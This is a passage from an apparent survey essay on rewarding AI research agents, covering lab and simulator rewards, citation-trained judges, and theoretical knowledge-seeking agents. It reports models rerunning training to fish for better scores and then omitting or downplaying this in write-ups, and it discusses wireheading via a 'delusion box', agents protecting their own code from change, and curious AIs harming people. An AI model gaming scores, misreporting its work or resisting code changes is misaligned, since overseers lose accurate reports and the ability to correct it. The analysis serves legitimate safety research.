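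*Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards partial progress. It converts physical measures, such as how clearly a new particle would stand out from the background, into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with each improvement. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model in simulated laboratories. The model's score on one evaluation rose from 0.506 to 0.631 after 12 updates, then fell to 0.620 after 16.

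Bisht and colleagues recommend training agents in simulators because an agent can repeat a simulated experiment thousands of times and learn from failures that no journal would publish. However, the agent also learns the simulator's errors, which experiments in a real laboratory would correct.

### Rewards from laboratory instruments

Periodic Labs is building laboratories where robots mix and heat powders to make new materials. Its investor a16z writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that nature becomes the training environment, and that once a material exists, its maker knows "definitively" whether the prediction was right. BenchFlow found only one large research agent trained on its own laboratory data, Periodic Neon, and reports that Neon's tests cover only X-ray diffraction analysis.

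In that task, a machine fires X-rays at a powder and records a pattern of peaks, and the model works out which crystals are present. Peaks from different crystals can overlap, so several answers may look possible. A fitting program based on known physics can check whether the proposed crystals explain the pattern. This gives a fast reward based on real measurements, but it rewards only interpreting an experiment, which is a much narrower skill than choosing one. The word "definitively" is also too strong, because a different mixture may fit nearly as well.

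*LabApprentice* (2026) describes a robotic chemistry system that gets feedback at every step. The agent records a claim, such as having dispensed 5 grams, and a balance, camera or other instrument checks it, so the agent learns about a mistake before the whole procedure fails. The model's weights stay fixed, but each run adds tools and experience to a store that later runs can use. *LabEvolver* (2026) takes a similar approach to pouring liquids and adjusting their acidity. Both systems learn from physical feedback without reinforcement learning. This feedback covers only whether a step, such as weighing a powder, was done correctly, so it can't be used to assess whether the step was worthwhile.

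Measured outcomes help models choose experiments. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), language models searching for genes that affect a cell made better choices about which genes to switch off when they could see the results of earlier rounds. Failed experiments are useful too. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

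The main obstacle to using such outcomes as rewards is the number that training requires. Faraday's training used 80 attempts per update and ran for at least 461 updates, or about 37,000 attempts. If each attempt took two months in a laboratory, one laboratory running them in sequence would need more than 6,000 years. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) simulates a more realistic budget by revealing 96 measurements per round from a public protein data set. With so little data, a change can seem to help by chance, so the paper uses a hidden test set to determine the final result.

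Designers can also reward predicted outcomes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trained a model to propose AI experiments and had another model predict the gain from each one, because running them all would have cost too much. A repeated proposal could have a high predicted gain without adding information, so the reward had to rank repeats below every valid new proposal.

Untested predictions can pile up quickly. GNoME, an AI system for finding new materials, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and by the time of publication other researchers had independently made 736 of them. Nobody could try to make them all, so the rest aren't necessarily wrong. But Cheetham and Seshadri assessed the proposed structures in 2024 and found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

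### When the right reward changes

Bisht and colleagues argue that the appropriate reward for an investigation changes as the investigators learn, a problem that better instruments and more data would not solve. Their running example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that would replace the liquid that carries lithium ions through a battery. They warn that an agent rewarded for agreement between simulation and experiment might discard a material that performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, when it should use the discrepancy to improve the simulation.

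The following numbers, which are invented, show how this could happen. Suppose the reward for each material is

$$r = 1 - \left|\log_{10}\frac{\sigma_{\text{sim}}}{\sigma_{\text{exp}}}\right|$$

where $\sigma_{\text{sim}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{exp}}$ are the simulated and measured conductivities.

| Material | Simulated | Measured | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.96 |
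| C | 10.0 | 0.1 | −1.00 |

If the agent decides which materials to include, it can raise its average reward from 0.30 to 0.96 by dropping C.

But C is the most informative of the three. Suppose the simulation treats it as one perfect crystal, while the real sample consists of small grains, and ions don't cross the boundaries between them easily. Resistance is the inverse of conductivity, and the resistances of the crystal and the boundaries add up. In matching units, the crystal's resistance is $1/10 = 0.1$ and the whole sample's is $1/0.1 = 10$, so the boundaries account for 9.9, or 99% of the total. Doubling the crystal's conductivity would improve the sample's by only about 0.5%, while halving the resistance of the boundaries would nearly double it. The researchers should therefore work on the boundaries instead of looking for better crystals. A reward for high simulated conductivity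 seemed sensible at the start, but it would now lead the agent to keep looking for better crystals.

The example is a strong case against this particular reward, but some fixed rewards would handle it better. Bisht and colleagues themselves propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis before testing it. If the score also covered every registered prediction, the agent would gain nothing by dropping C. They also suggest that an agent keep an explicit record of its beliefs and choose experiments by expected information gain, which would give it a reason to study C. A reward for predicting future measurements would also give the agent credit for repairing the simulation once the repair improved later predictions.

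The agent still has to judge whether an anomaly is real, since a badly attached electrode could also produce a low reading. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern that accepted theory ruled out, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years before it led to a Nobel Prize. Somebody must also decide how much conductivity matters compared with stability, cost and ease of manufacture, and those priorities can change when an experiment reveals a new bottleneck. A fixed formula can include all these aims, but whoever writes it would have to weigh them before knowing what the project will find.

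Agents seem to handle contrary results badly. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases.

### Tests on open-ended research

AI research is well suited to automation because its experiments run on computers and return results within hours. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran in October. The researchers asked agents to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

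GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after a correction for how much it slowed training, and seemed to be copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models then reran nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

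The agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a partial copy of the method but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a broader task with no single number to improve. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

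The agents began with reasonable hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment would detect a real effect only 20% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. A negative result would lower the chance only to 46%, which is too little to justify dropping the hypothesis. If the experiment detected a real effect 90% of the time instead, a negative result would lower the chance to about 10%. The agents could have run stronger experiments, since they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

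This complicates the argument about anomalies, because the agents in the Ríos-García evaluation mostly held on to beliefs despite contrary evidence, while these agents abandoned ideas on very little evidence. Rewarding agents for changing their minds would correct the first error but worsen the second. An agent needs to judge how strong the evidence is, and a reward for accurate probabilities would fit that skill better than a reward for persistence or revision.

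Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting experiments. The agents replaced marketable claims with negative results. Epoch's test had a different result, possibly because its agents had a score to raise, though the models and tasks also differed. Neither team trained its agents on the research task, so the results reflect habits from earlier training, which a suitable reward might change. Faraday's training rewards careful experiments and good use of a budget, but its tasks last an hour and come with a claim to test.

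Such a reward would need a reliable judge of research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But both final papers were poor, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

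## Rewarding citations and expert judgement

Scientists already judge research on a huge scale when they decide which papers to cite, and a designer can collect those judgements almost for free. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turn these judgements into a reward, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, which they measure by expected citations. To justify relying on a community's verdict, they cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought that agreement among competent critics sets the standard of taste.

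### A judge trained on pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted up to the end of 2024 on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before journals publish them. Raw citation counts favour old papers and large fields, so they paired each paper with another from the same subfield and about the same date. If the two papers had $c_{\text{hi}}$ and $c_{\text{lo}}$ citations, they kept the pair only when

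$$c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}\ge 8\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c_{\text{hi}}-c_{\text{lo}}}{c_{\text{hi}}}\ge 0.3$$

A pair of papers with 20 and 11 citations passes both tests, but a pair with 100 and 75 fails the second because the gap is only 25% of the higher count. The tests left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

A language model called Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO uses these rewards to train it. The model's answer can be checked, like the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, but it is a prediction about which paper readers cite more.

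The main test used pairs of papers in which one had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, unseen papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
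| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers posted after the base model's release, so memory of the papers can't explain the gains. A separate judge trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. But the training did not give Qwen a clear lead over larger models. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without citation training, and the difference of about one point between the two models is within the margin of error for 1,000 pairs.

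### An idea generator trained against the judge

The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. Nobody can look up the citations of a paper that doesn't exist, so the judge supplies the reward. The generator writes $G=8$ ideas for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea earns the share of its rivals that it beats:

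$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers idea $o_i$ to idea $o_j$. An idea that beats five of the other seven earns 0.71.

After training on 4,000 papers, the 30-billion-parameter generator produced better ideas than its untrained version 81.5% of the time, by majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On papers from later in 2025, it won 83.0% of the time. When the judge during training was an ordinary Qwen model that had not been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of the time, respectively. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a language model's preferences, and the citation data added less.

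The three evaluators, like the judge, predicted which idea would collect more citations. Their vote was right for 84.4% of real pairs, but the abstracts in those pairs were not written to win a vote among language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the proposed studies.

### Comparing new ideas with published ones

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that this judge compares papers with different aims, so it can learn to favour popular topics or impressive phrasing of results. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. Their reward model uses the goal and idea to predict which of five classes the paper's citations per year fall into.

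| Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| 40 or more | 5 |

The reward model predicted the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, and was within one class 90.6% of the time. Kale and colleagues trained it on half of the papers and the idea generator on the other half, so that the generator could not benefit from examples the reward model had memorised.

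In the final test, three GPT models compared each new idea with the published idea for the same goal and judged whether the new one was impactful. By majority vote, 51.7% of the trained generator's ideas passed, up from 30.7% before training. All three evaluators favoured the trained version, but GPT-5.1 passed 19.9% of the trained generator's ideas and GPT-4.1 passed 81.8%, so the percentages mean little by themselves.

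Comparing a machine-written idea with a published one is less circular than comparing two machine-written ideas, but it is still a vote on text. Kale and colleagues present as one of their successes a design for detecting faked faces with colour, infrared and depth cameras. The generated description includes the claim that the system achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built it. They credit the idea's success to its concrete technical detail, but a generator can invent detail as easily as it can invent results.

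### What a citation measures

Citation counts partly measure the size of a paper's audience. Suppose 2% of the 50,000 researchers in a fashionable field cite one paper, and 30% of the 500 researchers in a small field cite another. The first gets 1,000 citations and the second 150, even though the second matters to a much larger share of the people who can judge it. Tong and colleagues train their judge only on pairs of papers from the same field, so it never compares two papers like these. But their generator is allowed to move to another field or invent a new problem, and the judge must then compare ideas across fields, which it wasn't trained to do. Moving towards busy topics could be an easy way for the generator to win. Kale and colleagues adjust only for a paper's age, so their labels directly favour the larger parts of computer science.

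The judge may have learned partly what attracts attention. Although it learned from citations, it was slightly more accurate at predicting Altmetric scores, which track mentions in news, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents, than at predicting citations. Its success at predicting which of two papers reviewers scored higher suggests that it also learned something about quality, but those pairs were easy, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

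Author fame explains less of the judge's accuracy than one might expect, because the judge doesn't see authors' names and training improved its accuracy even on pairs of papers by the same academic. Fame could still have influenced the training labels, since researchers read and cite well-known colleagues more.

A high citation count does not establish that a result is right, since later papers also cite work to refute it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,099 real proposals to build a separate test of whether models can recognise unsound methods before anyone spends money on them.

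### The cost of delay

Tong and colleagues define impact as the sum of expected citations over all future years, weighted equally. But a reinforcement-learning agent usually discounts later rewards. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an impact of size $v$ that arrives after $t$ years is worth $0.95^t v$ today.

| Years until the impact | Share that counts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
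| 40 | 13% |

The agent will choose an improvement that proves useful after two years over a theory that proves useful after forty, unless the theory is about seven times as valuable.

Removing the discount doesn't solve the problem, because the designer can count only the citations that exist when training starts. In the test on 2025 papers, Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, less than 19 months after the oldest paper appeared. A paper might get one citation a year for twelve years and then fifty a year for the next ten. Under Kale and colleagues' scheme, it would be in the second-lowest class after twelve years. After 22 years, it would average 23 citations a year and be in the second-highest. A reward model trained at the earlier date would steer the generator away from ideas like this one. Older papers have longer citation records, but those records mostly show which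 questions used to matter.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Experts can rate an idea as soon as they read it. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 400 real research requests and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two researchers who had or were working towards PhDs rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models, which the paper also calls researchers, rated them on a longer scale. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter idea generator for that rater.

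The reward for an idea is

$$R=s_{\text{taste}}-\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-s_d}{4}-p_{\text{format}}-p_{\text{length}}$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the predicted rating. A grader gives each $s_d$, a mark from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The last two terms penalise a wrong layout and excessive length. Before scoring taste, another model rewrites the idea in neutral language so that salesmanship earns nothing.

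When Gu and colleagues removed the five general quality marks, the rater, GPT-5.6 Terra, preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. When they removed the personal taste score instead, it preferred the full system's ideas in 51 of 76. The quality marks therefore contributed more than the taste score, at least for this rater.

The next table shows how often each reward model put two ideas in the same order as the human researcher did.

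| Reward model trained on | Researcher 1's order | Researcher 2's order |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1's ratings | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2's ratings | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's ratings | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two people's tastes were similar enough that each one's ratings predicted the other's fairly well, which fits the large shared component that Gangloff found in mathematicians' selections. Ratings from language models predicted the two people's ratings much less accurately. The comparison isn't exact, because the reward models trained on the language models' ratings also read a literature review, but it is a reason for caution about the studies above, where only language models evaluated the final ideas.

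The two human researchers also compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The first researcher preferred his or her own generator's idea in 19 of 30 cases, and the second did in 17. Thirty coin tosses would give 19 or more heads about one time in ten, so these results are only weak evidence that the method works for people.

### How well models judge proposals

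Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested the judgement itself, using proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

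The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by giving each proposal the score of a random researcher from the other discussion pair, then checking whether the better-scoring proposal was the preferred one. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs of proposals.

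With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. A model answering at random would do that well about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed independently, at least one would do so about a third of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Human ratings also need to be collected and filtered carefully before they can serve as a reward. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Discussion and keeping only the strongly confident judgements raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a clear gap in scores raised it further. A laboratory that paid experts for quick, separate ratings might therefore train its models largely on noise.

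*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with those of research communities. Six models were given the literature up to 2025 and generated more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which were matched against papers published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that the models had not spotted opportunities people missed. Nobody tested the proposals, so the experts could have undervalued unfamiliar ideas, but the simpler explanation is that the ideas were weaker.

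Predicting citations appears easier than judging proposals, but results vary by test. *TastyBench*, an early study from December 2025, found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, and suggested that citations may be a flawed proxy.

### What training would do to the signal

The people whose citations trained these judges did not know a model would learn from them. If many laboratories rewarded agents for predicted citations, Goodhart's law would apply to the literature itself, because the agents' papers would be used to train the next judge.

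Papers already arrive faster than people can comfortably screen them. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. People would have little attention to spare for the extra papers written by agents trained to collect citations, though none of this is evidence that anyone is training such agents.

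If the number of papers doubles and readers have no more time, each paper gets half as much attention on average. Readers have to rely more on titles, abstracts and familiar names, so their citations contain less information about the work. An agent could also cite itself. If it writes 24 papers in a year and each one cites all the earlier ones, it gives itself 276 citations. A designer can easily exclude self-citations, but it is harder to exclude citations from other agents that learned from the same judge and therefore crowded into the same topics.

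Training the judge only on papers from before machine-made citations became common would keep those citations out of its training data, but it would also tie the judge to the preferences of that period and leave it untrained on fields that appeared later. Tong and colleagues suggest carrying out some of the generated ideas in future work. The designer could then reward an actual finding instead of an idea's predicted popularity, though experts would still need time to read the finding.

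## Knowledge as the final goal of an agent

A system trained with a reward for novelty, replication or citations may end up with some other goal. Theorists have separately studied what an agent would do if it pursued knowledge for its own sake and had no limit on its ability to reason. No computer could run these idealised agents, but they make no errors of calculation, so any bad behaviour comes from their goals or starting beliefs.

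### AIXI

The best known of these agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins without knowing what sort of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It discards any program that contradicts $h$, the history of its actions and observations so far. Each remaining program $q$, with a length of $|q|$ bits, gets a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, and the total weight is

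$$\rho(h)=\sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ h}2^{-|q|}$$

An extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones. It then uses the weighted programs to look ahead. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the calculation in two parts:

$$V(ha)=\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,V(hao),\qquad V(h)=w\,u(h)+\max_a V(ha)$$

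The first part gives the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, averaged over every observation $o$ that might follow. The second gives the value of a history, which is the utility at that moment, $u(h)$, weighted by $w$, plus the value of the best next action. For AIXI, $u(h)$ is the latest reward. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. Both programs predict that pressing a button gives a reward of 0.2. The shorter one predicts that pulling a lever gives no reward, and the longer one predicts a reward of 1 per pull. With one step left, AIXI presses the button, because the lever's expected reward is only 0.11. With ten steps left, it tries the lever first and switches to the button if the lever gives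 no reward. The expected total is 2.71, compared with 2.0 for pressing only the button. AIXI seeks the information only for the rewards it leads to, so knowledge is an instrumental goal for it.

Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI is also unrealistic because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, it exchanges actions and observations with its environment from the outside, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world and that the world can damage.

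### Knowledge-seeking agents

AIXI needs a teacher to supply its rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau replaced them with a utility that the agent computes from its own beliefs:

$$u(h)=-\rho(h)$$

Since $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit, the agent gains utility by ruling hypotheses out. In the example above, it learns nothing from pressing the button, because both programs predict the same payment. Pulling the lever eliminates one of the programs, so the agent pulls it even if only one step is left, and afterwards has no use for either device. The agent values only what it will know at a fixed distance in the future, so it would accept years of dull work on a telescope if it knew more at the end.

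This version does not distinguish noise from knowledge. Its hypotheses are programs that predict every observation exactly, so different programs predict each possible sequence of coin tosses. Each toss rules out about half of these programs by weight, and after ten tosses about a thousandth of the weight remains. Tossing a coin therefore seems as informative as running a real experiment, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

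*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) solves this by allowing hypotheses that assign probabilities to outcomes and by using information gain as the utility. No toss rules out the hypothesis that a coin is fair, so once the agent is confident of it, further tosses teach it almost nothing. The same would be true of random keys from an encryption device.

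Orseau proved that the original agent, with suitable weightings of the future, eventually does as well as an agent that already knows its environment. Orseau and colleagues proved that the noise-tolerant agent learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, does not count noise as information, and avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. However, *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a software demonstration of such agents, points out that in the most general settings there are always hypotheses the agent can't falsify, because they make the same predictions about everything it observes.

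All these theorems concern the agent's own learning. None of them says what happens to anybody else in the environment.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what idealised agents would do if they could tamper with their own senses. Their "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. The agent writes a program that the box uses to change each observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that reason like AIXI but have different utility functions.

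| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached the goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Eliminating hypotheses | Does not keep using it |

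A reward-seeking agent may use the box without being certain that it exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will use the box by the time $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is 67% when $\bar r$ is 0.5. A goal-seeking agent may act on a far smaller probability, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes 20 steps and faking the evidence takes 5, any probability above $2^{-15}$, or about one in 33,000, is enough.

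The reward-seeking agent can still observe the world because it overwrites only its reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so can no longer see the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by doing this. It can predict the output of a program it wrote, so the output doesn't rule out any hypotheses about the world behind the box, and using the box would hide the observations that do. Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't prove it, and their argument is for an agent that already knows how its environment works. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. The argument also assumes that the box contains no source of randomness. Orseau's original agent would be drawn to a box of random bits, just as it would be to coin flips, but the noise-tolerant version would not.

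Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because only a change to its code could end the supply of perfect rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent needs more than survival, but it must also prevent changes to its code so that it can keep choosing informative actions.

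They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn or understand any task a human can. This is reasonable if the main worry is that an AI will deceive itself, but the agent's resistance to self-deception could be a disadvantage for the people around it. A knowledge-seeking agent stays interested in every part of its environment, while a reward-seeking agent with a working delusion box has little reason to interfere with the world beyond protecting itself and the box.

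Agents with goals other than knowledge may also avoid the delusion box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent whose goal is to cure patients would then recognize that the box changes only what it observes and leaves the patients ill. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway, such as the agent mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

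### Experiments that cannot be undone

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, meaning that the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best still possible from wherever it has ended up.

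They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause its own destruction. For a capable agent in the real world, incapacitation would be a severe loss of ability.

The proof uses possibilities that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has tried some action 50 times without benefit. Its experience so far is consistent with a computable environment in which the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never made the 51st attempt would do badly in that environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent must make it. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 of them, and that chance falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

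The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly perfect rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also doesn't establish when the disaster happens. The theorem shows that designers should not ask for a guarantee that an agent will become optimal in every computable environment. It doesn't predict what real AI systems will do, because they have no such guarantee.

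The result applies to any event, including ones that harm people. For example, it implies that the agent eventually either releases a lethal virus or loses the ability to release one.

AIXI avoids this fate because it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this step never comes. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another attempt is then not worth the lost reward, so AIXI stops trying the action, even though it might miss something better.

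The theorem concerns agents that maximise reward, so it does not show that a pure knowledge-seeker would destroy itself. Orseau and colleagues' proof about traps suggests that their agent would take some care. However, a trap in their sense ends the agent's own learning, so the term does not cover an experiment that kills everyone else and leaves the agent free to continue.

Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The exploration is therefore only as safe as the mentor's judgement. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring.

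### Musk's plan for a curious AI

Elon Musk has proposed something like a knowledge-seeking agent as a way to make AI safe. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said the plan was to build a good AGI "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand ..." (Fortune, 2023). He argued that such an AI would favour humanity because a universe with people is much more interesting than one without them. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to follow a moral code could end up doing the opposite of what the code requires.

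Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ..." A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but after seeing the result they returned to other experiments, including unpleasant ones. An AI might also dissect a few thousand people to work out the general principles, then study simulations instead.

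Alexander also objected that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. An AI rewarded for curious behaviour might explore jungles and distant moons in training because its goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could then know everything about the empty space that remained. Alexander thought understanding the universe was an admirable goal for an AI, but not a sufficient safety plan. He preferred an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop.

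Musk gave a fuller version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that an AI has to exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and last. It would also want to find out what becomes of humanity. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, objected that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people have created protected areas for chimpanzees, although they could have exterminated them.

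Patel also asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could make from their atoms. Musk replied that wiping out humanity would only slightly increase the number of nearly identical robots and would destroy all the information associated with people. He called the outcome a matter of probability and said he did not expect humans to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are.

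He repeated the case for curiosity in an interview broadcast in October 2026. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that a curious AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution.

### Interesting to study, but not free

Whether Musk's argument works depends partly on what "understand" means. If it means predicting well, people are a source of prediction errors. Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things* (2026), noting that Musk's question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. If understanding means seeking surprise, random noise is a better source of it than people are, as Alexander noted.

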